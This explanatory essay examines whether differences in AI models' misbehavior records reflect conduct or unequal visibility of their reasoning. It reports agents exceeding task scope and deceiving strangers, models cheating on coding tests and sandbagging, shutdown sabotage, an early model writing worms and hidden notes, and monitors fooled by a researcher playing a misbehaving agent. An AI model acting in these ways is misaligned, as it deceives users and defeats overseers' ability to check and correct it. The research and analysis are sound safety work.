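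The test also encouraged some of this behavior. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. If some models had more of these runs than others, that could explain part of the gap. The misconfiguration can't explain all of the behavior, since some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters, and not told the agents to leave real people alone.

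AISI reports that one agent considered adopting a new identity after someone challenged its code, so the investigators probably read at least some of its reasoning. The report doesn't make clear whether they could read as much of every model's reasoning. Knowing this would not change the number of actions, but it would matter for interpreting them, because AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. An agent that attacks a stranger it believes is part of a test is dangerous, but it has not made the same decision as one that knows the stranger is real.

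### A model that cheated too often to measure

GPT-5.6 Sol looks much worse in another test. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses a model's successes and failures to calculate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

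METR (2026) received the final version of Sol, a second version without safety restrictions, and access to the raw chain of thought. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

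METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts the test. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

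METR also reports that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, the program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. This compares the models' behavior directly, but METR doesn't give any of the rates, so readers can't tell whether Sol cheated slightly more often than the next model or several times as often. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how much cheating it observes.

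Sol ranks first in detected cheating. Cheating shows up in a model's actions, but testers have to spot it among thousands of lines of code, and a remark in the reasoning such as "I'll look for the test file" can help them find it. METR had Sol's reasoning to help it. If it tested some of the earlier models without their raw reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of their cheating, and Sol's first place would partly reflect better detection.

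METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its chain of thought, monitored its use inside the company and told METR about incidents. Since these practices had exposed cheating and concealment, METR thought they would probably also expose something worse. It said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. One of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment. By this reasoning, a low rate of misbehavior is reassuring only if the tester has reason to believe that detection still works.

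### Differences that access can't explain

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate among the public models METR had tested this way, but only one of its 35 runs at AISI was affected. These results are compatible because exploiting a faulty coding test and deceiving a stranger on GitHub are different acts, and a model may be prone to one and not the other. Similarly, o3 did well in most of Anthropic's tests but gave more false answers than Claude to OpenAI's factual questions. The tests don't all measure a single tendency to misbehave, so they can't produce a single ranking of models.

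The most convincing evidence for real differences comes from comparing models made by the same company. In OpenAI's scheming tests, o3 did better than o4-mini and Sonnet 4 did better than Opus 4. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of both its models from users, and Anthropic treated both of its models alike, so unequal visibility can't have produced either gap. In Anthropic's own earlier tests, Sonnet 4 also appeared much more robustly aligned than Opus 4. These differences within each company make it misleading to call either one well-behaved.

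In one case, the developer offered an explanation for the difference. Before Anthropic released Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version that customers never used, and found that it engaged in strategic deception far more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. The early version tried to write self-propagating worms, invented legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic blamed the results largely on a training problem that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It believed that the released model behaved roughly like other deployed models, but had no results for it on Apollo's tests.

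It is less clear whether these differences are large enough to explain the record. Among the five models that VentureBeat lists, the highest blackmail rate is only 1.2 times the lowest. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5's rate was about seven times Sol's. METR's catalogue also contains seven times as many public cases from Anthropic as from OpenAI, but the match doesn't show that AISI's result explains the catalogue, which involves older Claude models doing different things and gives no total from which to calculate a rate. A real difference in one test can justify suspicion of a model in similar situations, but it can't show how much of an uneven record is due to conduct.

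### The comparison that METR chose not to invite

METR's pilot of February and March 2026 could have provided a fairer comparison, because the same testers read raw reasoning from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also told METR about incidents they had not made public.

METR chose not to encourage such comparisons. It wrote a private report for each company before preparing the public one, and a company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the disclosure of any of its non-public information. A company with embarrassing results could therefore have withdrawn, and a ranking of the four companies in the report might leave out the worst performer. There is no evidence that any company did this, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal from the public.

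METR acknowledges that the companies' redactions removed some interesting supporting details, and that the public report does not note these removals. It says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which influenced the exit terms and how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR still had more independence here than in its evaluation of Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. METR understood that review to be about confidential information, and says that it did not change any of its conclusions because of the review.

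The pilot's conclusions about conduct concern AI agents in general. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR drew on the incidents in its catalogue and gave little weight to tests of what models are inclined to do or to staged demonstrations, which would include the blackmail scenarios.

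Even in this exercise, the four companies did not receive equal scrutiny. A METR researcher, invited by a member of Anthropic's staff, spent several weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR reports no similar test at the other three companies, so the lack of such a finding there is not evidence of how well their monitors work.

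The monitors would have caught the researcher's plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that reading the reasoning of current models is likewise likely to work, because the companies' most capable models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A comparison of models based on that reasoning would still need a way to tell a model's actual plans from ideas it wrote down but never meant to act on.

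## The view that readable reasoning is poor evidence of misbehavior

Readers of a chain of thought can't yet reliably tell whether a motive it suggests affected what the model did. A third view holds that this makes readable reasoning poor evidence of misbehavior. The text can suggest a bad motive that had no effect, and it can leave out or excuse one that did. If so, outsiders catch more of what an open developer's models do but also misread more of it. A developer that hides the reasoning avoids such misreadings but gives up a possible defense, because a chain of thought sometimes shows that an alarming act was a misunderstanding.

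### What models leave out

The best-known evidence that chains of thought omit things is a test that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They planted a cause for a model's answer, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the test and repeats it on other models.

The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose it picks B. The tester then asks the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the tester assumes that the hint changed its answer and searches the chain of thought for any mention of the professor. Often the model argues for C from the subject matter alone and never mentions the professor. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.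 Runs in which the model stays with B or moves to D don't count.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Outsiders can't score this test without a model's raw reasoning, which was visible to customers for both models. As with the early counts of evaluation awareness, outsiders could therefore find concealment only in models whose reasoning they could read, and readers had no figure for OpenAI's o1 to compare with Claude's 25%.

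Young gave twelve open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the new judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

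Even when anyone can read all of the reasoning, how candid it appears depends heavily on the judge, and so, in part, does the ranking of models. The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% on the same runs. Some models also change rank considerably, although Young writes that the ranking stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of twelve under the first judge and first under the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

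Disclosure also depends on what the model has to admit. The models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those attributed to the model's own earlier answer. If this holds outside multiple-choice tests, people who search chains of thought will find a lot of conduct that sounds like cheating and miss less obvious faults, such as deferring to what the user seems to believe.

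A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning isn't necessarily hiding it. Some of the computation behind an answer may never become text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that meaningless filler text made several leading models more accurate on artificial tasks, though it doesn't claim that this would get misbehavior past a monitor in realistic conditions.

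### Text that incriminates wrongly

Omissions mostly make a model look more innocent than it is. Other features of the text can make it look guiltier.

A model may write down a bad option without taking it. One post that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list as strategic deception concerns GPT-5.2 Thinking, which left all 567 questions of a test blank and then began to consider faking completion with scripts or an altered web address. The scripts are more damning than the blank answers, but the published description doesn't say that the model ever tried them.

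A summarizer can introduce its own errors. Another post contains a screenshot of Claude's displayed "Thought process" in which the summarizer's refusal apparently appeared where users expect Claude's reasoning. The message objects that the thinking it was given contains text hidden in unusual encodings. It says that its job is to rewrite Claude's genuine thinking, not to process concealed instructions, and refuses to continue.

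Shaffer Shane and colleagues offer the screenshot as possible evidence that Claude was trying to deceive its summarizer, but warn that they could not verify it. The user may instead have put encoded text into the prompt, and the summarizer may have mistaken Claude's ordinary reasoning about it for an attack. Or the user may have faked the image. Anthropic could check the screenshot against the raw chain of thought, but the user who posted it and the people who read it cannot.

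A model's incriminating words can also come from the prompt. When Gemini planned to "look objective", the user had apparently asked it for a mocking tone. The researchers think the request was separate from Gemini's mistaken belief that someone was testing it, but the request makes the passage's scheming tone less surprising. The problem is worse in experiments that tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then show it that its developers want something else. If the model writes that it must protect its goal, it may be revealing a motive or just following its instructions.

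### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all at AISI, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the evidence for scheming has weaknesses of this kind. They compare it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. But the ape researchers mostly wrote down the impressive moments and did not count the rest.

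The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only begged for an orange.

Like the water bird example, a striking line in a transcript is hard to evaluate on its own. A researcher also needs to know how many transcripts contain nothing similar, and how often the same words appear when the model has no reason to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that researchers often treat the chain of thought as the model's actual thoughts, although this is contested. Some researchers have even interpreted a model's failure to mention a planted hint as an attempt to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out that models scheme, and they want control conditions and clearer hypotheses because they take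 the risk seriously.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer such criticisms with incidents from ordinary use. Nobody designed those situations to provoke scheming, so the complaint about contrived experiments mostly doesn't apply. They also argue that public evidence of what agents do would remain useful even if chains of thought stopped being reliable. This is a good defense of the evidence about actions, but a much weaker defense of the passages of reasoning. People post transcripts because they are striking, and there is no comparison group of dull ones, so the 698 incidents are closer to the notes of Washoe's trainers than to Terrace's complete record.

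### A shutdown that looked like self-preservation

A model's reasoning can also be evidence in its favor, as it was in a dispute over shutdown resistance. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), a model worked through math problems until it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

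This looked like a survival instinct that was stronger in OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested that explanation in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). The team built a similar environment, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition, and read the reasoning that followed the shutdown message.

| What the team told Gemini | Runs with immediate compliance |
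|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the team counted any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

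When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its work. In 89% of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. These remarks suggested the clearer instruction in the third row. The team then gave the same instruction to o3 and o4-mini, and neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The team could therefore take an explanation from one model's reasoning and test it on two other models without reading theirs.

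Google had an interest in clearing Gemini, but anyone with access to the models can repeat the experiment. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, but it worked less well than DeepMind's. One of Palisade's prompts said that shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction", yet o3 and Grok 4 still resisted, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. The DeepMind team also found Palisade's prompts less effective than its own when it tested them.

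The later journal version of Palisade's study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that resistance differs substantially between models and also depends on how clear the instruction is and where it appears. The differences between models are therefore real, but they may reflect how models handle conflicting orders rather than how much they "want" to survive.

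People who commented on the DeepMind analysis disagreed about how reassuring this is. One argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what safety researchers have long predicted, since staying on helps with almost any goal. A firm order to allow shutdown may outweigh that reason without removing it. A defender of the analysis replied that a model that resists only to finish its assigned task is much easier to control than one with a lasting goal of its own. A Palisade researcher has since agreed that the resistance comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, though the two sides remain further apart on how worrying it is.

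Unclear or loaded instructions don't explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw scheming almost disappear once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. But it also describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash had positive interactions with another model and then disabled that model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. One of the researchers told Fortune that their prompts had contained no language stressing the goal's importance.

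### Telling confusion from intent

In 2026, a group of researchers studied how to establish whether a model that did something suspicious had done it intentionally, a general problem they called "model incrimination". Working mainly with open-weight models, they used control runs to rule out trivial explanations and read the reasoning for possible motives. They then changed the prompt in ways that should alter the behavior under one motive but not another. Where they could, they checked the result with a different method, such as removing certain sentences from the reasoning and letting the model continue.

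In one experiment, R1 took a simple math test and found a note from a "previous instance" of itself, which said it had deliberately made the questions too easy so that nobody could use the results to judge models for autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked, R1 denied noticing anything suspicious in 46.9% of runs. Its reasoning often argued that it was the same model and so should stand by the earlier decision. When the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing developer, the rate of false answers fell to 7.4%. When they kept the original note but filtered sentences about shared identity out of R1's reasoning, the rate was 33%. The shared identity R1 cited was therefore a real cause of the false answers, though apparently not the only one.

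Another experiment gave R1 a sandbagging test like the one Apollo gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a document in the test, R1 would face unlearning if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. R1 sometimes answered badly on purpose, which looks like self-protection, but its reasoning showed that it was often confused about whether the user wanted a good score or a bad one.

R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs when the researchers only added that the aim was to measure its maximum ability, because it often decided that the document mattered more. The researchers then tried two less direct changes. In one, they dropped a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the warning as a note for developers, and made the document longer. In the other, they moved the warning into a log of deleted text, which implied that the user had not meant the model to see it. R1 largely stopped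 sandbagging in both versions, even though the consequences still applied. The researchers concluded that R1 had misunderstood what the user wanted.

A model's excuses after the fact are less trustworthy than its earlier reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking for clues, but in 76.8% of runs it read the file that contained the answer. When questioned afterward about its own run, it tended to call this legitimate, though it condemned the same behavior when the researchers presented it from an outside perspective. Whether it raised the idea of cheating before it started was a very good predictor of whether it went on to cheat, so dismissing all such remarks as idle speculation would have meant discarding good evidence.

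The researchers also tried their two sandbagging changes on o3, whose full reasoning they could not read. The changes worked again, and they wrote that confusion explained nearly all of o3's sandbagging too. A co-author of an earlier study of o3 objected in the comments. That study had varied both the prompt's wording and the consequences of a high score. Across several wordings, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. A model that had merely misread the prompt should have underperformed in both cases.

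The objector also argued that an investigator who tries enough changes to a prompt can make almost any misbehavior disappear and then call the model confused. He added that models can easily reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted what they did. The researchers replied that they had designed the changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked. But they conceded that their conclusion about o3 was too strong, and said that seeing more of its reasoning would have helped.

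By the end, the objector was claiming only that some part of o3's sandbagging served to avoid the consequences. The researchers thought this plausible, but the two sides still disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Confusion was a more convincing explanation for R1's behavior, because both its reasoning and the reruns supported it. R1's openness helped clear it of misbehavior, but nobody in the dispute could use the full reasoning from the disputed runs to settle the question for o3.

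### When reasoning text should count

Reasoning with no matching action is a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't count as misbehavior on its own. The evidence of misbehavior is much stronger when the reasoning matches what the model did. In the contract example, anyone with the file can confirm that the assistant's statement was false, and its reasoning makes an honest mistake unlikely. The motive is less certain, since the line about sparing the user from having to resend the file could be a rationalization.

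An investigator can test the motive by removing one explanation and running the model again, for example by telling it that the user is happy to resend the file. If the false reports stop, the wish to save the user trouble probably played a part. If they continue, something else is causing them. The investigator should choose these changes before seeing the results, because otherwise it is too easy to keep adding instructions until the behavior goes away. The investigator should also vary what the model stands to gain or lose, as the earlier study of o3 did.

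Even if an explanation of this kind holds up, the case still counts as misbehavior, because the user never asked for a false report. The DeepMind team itself warns that ambiguous instructions can lead to real harm when agents act on their own. The explanation would mean that the model misjudged what the user wanted rather than pursued an aim of its own. An investigator can run such tests on a closed model through the API and judge it by its actions, but without seeing its reasoning, they have to guess which explanations are worth testing.

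## How much does reading the reasoning raise the number of cases caught?

An observer also has to guess earlier, when choosing which of a thousand ordinary-looking runs to examine. To measure how much reading the model's reasoning helps with this choice, researchers take runs in which they already know what the model did, show them to a monitor (usually a second AI model) with and without the reasoning, and compare how many cases of misbehavior the monitor catches. Reading the reasoning nearly always helps, often a great deal. But the gain varies so much between models that hiding the reasoning could remove a few cases from one model's record and most of the cases from another's.

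### How OpenAI scores a monitor

Measuring a detection rate requires a way of knowing what the model did that doesn't depend on the monitor. For its December 2025 study of monitorability, OpenAI put together 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. The evaluations are of three kinds, which differ in how OpenAI determines what the model did.

In an intervention evaluation, the tester changes one thing in the prompt, as in the tests with misleading hints. If the model's answers shift, that change must be the cause, and the monitor has to find evidence of this in the transcript.

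A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires a particular theorem. Human experts write down the solutions in advance. A model that gets the right answer must have followed one of them, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In an outcome-property evaluation, the tester can check the model's output directly. One such evaluation gives the model a programming task designed so that no honest program can pass all the tests. If the model's program passes them anyway, the model has presumably cheated, and the monitor is supposed to flag it. If the task turns out to be possible after all, an honest program that passes would be wrongly counted as cheating.

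A monitor could catch every case by flagging every run, so the score also has to account for false alarms. OpenAI uses a score called g-mean², and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the code for it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of innocent runs that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the misbehavior and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent runs scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging everything scores 0, tossing a coin scores about 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1. A higher score can mean more cases caught, fewer false alarms, or both, so it can't be converted directly into a number of extra cases caught.

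Intervention evaluations need another step. Suppose a model picks answer C in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with one. The hint adds 60 points, so it explains about three quarters of the C answers given with the hint, but nobody can tell which ones because the model would sometimes have picked C anyway. OpenAI therefore gives the monitor full credit for detection if it reports the hint in at least three quarters of those C answers, regardless of which ones.

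This calculation can go wrong when the hint has little effect. OpenAI runs each version of a question only 30 times, so a useless hint can appear to work by chance. The original study kept every question with a measured effect above zero. In a sandbagging test, monitorability then seemed to fall late in one model's training. Guan and colleagues later concluded that the fall wasn't real, because by that stage the model was hardly sandbagging and the monitor was penalized for not flagging ordinary mistakes as deliberate. OpenAI now uses some of the runs to choose the questions and the others to score the monitor, and it considers the late results from that test too unreliable to report.

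OpenAI calls its measure monitorability rather than faithfulness because a chain of thought can leave things out and still be enough for a monitor. Guan and colleagues describe a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that knows that fact can still follow it.

### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. One clear exception was a test of whether a monitor can recognize reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low.

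The gain also depends on how long the model and the monitor reason. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. Stronger monitors caught more, and giving the monitor more time to reason helped most when it could read the chain of thought. A developer with the raw reasoning and plenty of computing power therefore has two advantages over an outsider with neither.

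An outsider can at least question the model afterward. OpenAI asked several of its own models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while they still had access to their original reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question improved it further. Most of the benefit came from reading the new chain of thought that the question produced, and monitors that saw only the model's reply gained less. A customer of a closed model can ask the same question but sees only the reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

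OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring for its safety work, so it has an interest in finding that the method works. It also warns that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognize them as tests. But outside tests also showed an improvement. In January 2026, METR reported that the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% for GPT-5 when monitors could read its raw reasoning, and from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they could read summaries of its reasoning. These figures include corrections METR made in July.

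The gain for Claude may be smaller because the summaries left out what the monitors needed, or because the monitors already caught 72% of cases without any reasoning and had less room to improve. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right. We also can't tell which model is easier to monitor, because the results for the two models are not directly comparable. Given Claude's smaller gain, it is unsafe to assume that readable reasoning adds 28 points to every model's detection rate.

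### What the answer leaves out

Young's tests with misleading hints show the difference between models in more detail. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took the cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "stolen".

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
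|---|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Reading the reasoning would reveal the hint in about 2.7 times as many cases as reading the answers. Someone who read only the answers would miss it in about two thirds of the 10,506 cases. In more than half of all cases, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, while almost none mentioned it only in the answer. Someone who read both would miss it in the 11.8% of cases where neither mentioned it.

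The share of cases that appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-R1 was near the lower end, at 23.7%. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models was near the upper end. It followed the hint in 819 cases and mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of them, but never in its answers. If OpenAI had offered this model only through a service that hides the reasoning, readers would have found no cases instead of about 760.

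A tester could still find some of this influence without reading the reasoning, by asking the same questions with and without the hint and comparing the answers. That would show how often the hint changed the answer, but not which individual answers it changed.

Much of the gap comes from how little some models write in their answers. In its reasoning on an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the supposed answer key said C, and chose C. Its answer was just the letter C. Young found that most cases in the models with the largest gaps were like this. A one-letter answer leaves out the influence of a hint, but it also leaves out every other reason, including good ones. The gap might be much smaller on tasks that require the model to explain its answer.

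Longer answers can also mislead in other ways. On a question about diabetic patients and catheters, Step-3.5-Flash cited the "provided answer key" without mentioning that the prompt described unauthorized access to it. R1 gave the same wrong answer but supported it with a medical explanation that had never appeared in its reasoning. A reader without the chain of thought would probably have taken R1's explanation for an honest mistake, even though R1 is one of the models that most often admit to using a hint. Young also quotes gpt-oss deciding not to say in its final reasoning that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young takes this as evidence of active concealment, but gpt-oss could also have been trying to write a clearer answer.

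The exact percentages depend on the keyword search. It counts a chain of thought that mentions the professor only to dismiss the suggestion the same as one that follows it. Words such as "source" and "pattern", which Young used for two other kinds of hint, can appear for unrelated reasons. The search can also miss paraphrases. It found a mention of the hint in 87.8% of the chains, well above Claude Sonnet 4's 69.7% for nearly the same cases in *Lie to Me*. A stricter judge might also have accepted fewer of the answers, so it's unclear whether the gap would grow or shrink.

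The choice of method also changes which hints the models seem to hide most. Sonnet, acting as the judge, rated the models less candid about a professor's opinion than about a stolen answer key. In the keyword search, the professor's opinion was the hint they mentioned most openly, appearing in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. Some models may have mentioned the professor without admitting that the opinion decided their answer, and the judge could treat those cases differently from the keyword search.

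A smaller problem is that about 6.5% of the runs reached a length cap, which could have cut off an answer before it mentioned the hint. Young estimates that this changed the overall figure by at most about three percentage points. But 27% of Step-3.5-Flash's runs reached the cap, so that model's 94.7% may be too high. Young gives no such warning about the gpt-oss figure.

Young's data contain only cases in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer, so they show how many cases a reader might miss but not how many innocent runs the reader would wrongly flag.

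### Asking a closed model to reason in its answer

A tester who can't read a model's hidden reasoning might ask it to write out its steps in the answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether this works as a substitute by comparing the two kinds of reasoning in six open and proprietary models.

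The two kinds of reasoning differed in features such as how much the model talked to itself, checked its work, and went back to try another approach. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two kinds apart with over 90% accuracy. The differences were larger on harder questions and in cases where the reasoning changed the final answer. They matter mainly because, in the tests of covert behavior, the visible version often didn't contain the same evidence.

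In the sandbagging tests, some models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 covertly underperformed in 47% of cases when it reasoned in its answer, but in 8% when it used its normal thinking. When it reasoned in its answer, it left out explicit statements of intent. In a separate test with hints, monitors also had more trouble detecting a hint's influence when models that knew about the monitoring reasoned in their answers.

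So an outsider who asks a closed model to reason aloud can't assume that the result is as informative as the hidden chain of thought. Finding nothing suspicious in the visible reasoning is weaker evidence of good conduct than finding nothing suspicious in the hidden chain. Classifiers that had learned to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart in other companies' models did badly on Claude models, which suggests that the two kinds differ in another way there. The same prompt would therefore not give a tester an equal view of every closed model.

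### How unequal detection distorts a comparison

The effect on a comparison between models follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of runs in which a model misbehaves, s the observer's detection rate, and f the false-positive rate. The observer correctly flags a share ps of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f. Together these make up the flagged share:

flagged share = ps + (1 − p)f

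Suppose two models each read 1,000 contracts, and each gives a false report about 100 of them, so p is 10% for both. An observer who can read the first model's reasoning catches 80% of its false reports. For the second model, the observer sees only the actions and answers, and catches 52%. In both cases, the observer wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs.

For the first model, the observer flags 80 false reports and 45 of the 900 honest ones, a total of 125 runs. For the second, the observer flags 52 false reports and 45 honest ones, a total of 97. The first model looks worse by both the number of false reports caught and the total number of runs flagged, although the two models behaved identically. If someone later checked the flagged runs and published only the real cases, the relative difference would grow, because removing the honest runs would leave 80 cases against 52.

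The detection rates come from METR's figures for GPT-5, but the rest of the example is invented. Those figures show how far detection can shift for one model in one set of tests, not how well users or journalists detect false reports about contracts.

An observer who knows s and f can work backward. Subtracting f from both sides of the equation leaves p(s − f) on the right, so the true rate is:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

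Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. It gives (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10% for the first model and (9.7% − 5%) / (52% − 5%) = 10% for the second, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

Unequal detection can make the worse-behaved of two models look better, even if the observer publishes every real case it catches. Suppose the second model gives false reports about 140 contracts instead of 100. The observer catches 52% of these, or about 73, which is still fewer than the 80 it catches for the better-behaved model.

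| Model | True rate | Detection rate | Real cases caught | Honest runs flagged | All flagged runs | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visible | 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 125 | 10% |
| Reasoning hidden | 10% | 52% | 52 | 45 | 97 | 10% |
| Reasoning hidden, worse conduct | 14% | 52% | about 73 | 43 | about 116 | 14% |

With these detection rates, the model with hidden reasoning could misbehave in up to 15% of runs without the observer catching more real cases from it than from the other model. That is about 1.5 times the other model's rate of misbehavior. If the model with hidden reasoning misbehaved in 30% of runs, the observer would catch 156 cases from it, and it would look worse than the other model. Unequal access can therefore explain a modest difference between two models much more easily than a very large one.

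The example uses the same false-positive rate for both models, but an observer who reads reasoning may also flag plans that the model rejected. If this raised the first model's false-positive rate from 5% to 8%, the observer would wrongly flag 72 honest runs instead of 45, bringing the total flagged to 152. The model with visible reasoning would look worse because the observer caught more of its misbehavior and wrongly flagged more of its honest runs. The formula can correct for both effects only if someone has measured the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately for each model.

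Hidden reasoning also makes the corrected estimate less certain. With 1,000 runs and known values of s and f, the 95% margin of error on the 10% estimate is about 2.7 percentage points for the first model and 3.9 for the second. An observer would need about twice as many runs of the second model to estimate its true rate as precisely.

### Why one correction can't serve every model

Using the same rates in the formula for every closed model would produce new errors. If the observer used the first model's 80% detection rate to correct the second model's 97 flagged runs, the estimate would be 6.3% instead of 10%. METR's corrected figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give yet another adjustment, because the drop from 78% to 72% removes only about one real case in thirteen, compared with about one in three for GPT-5's drop from 80% to 52%.

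Detection rates also depend on how severe the misbehavior is. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, reports that a classifier for detecting misbehavior caught 20 of 21 severe incidents and 69% of a broader set of 63 borderline incidents. An observer with the same access to two models could therefore catch a larger share of incidents from the one whose misbehavior is more severe.

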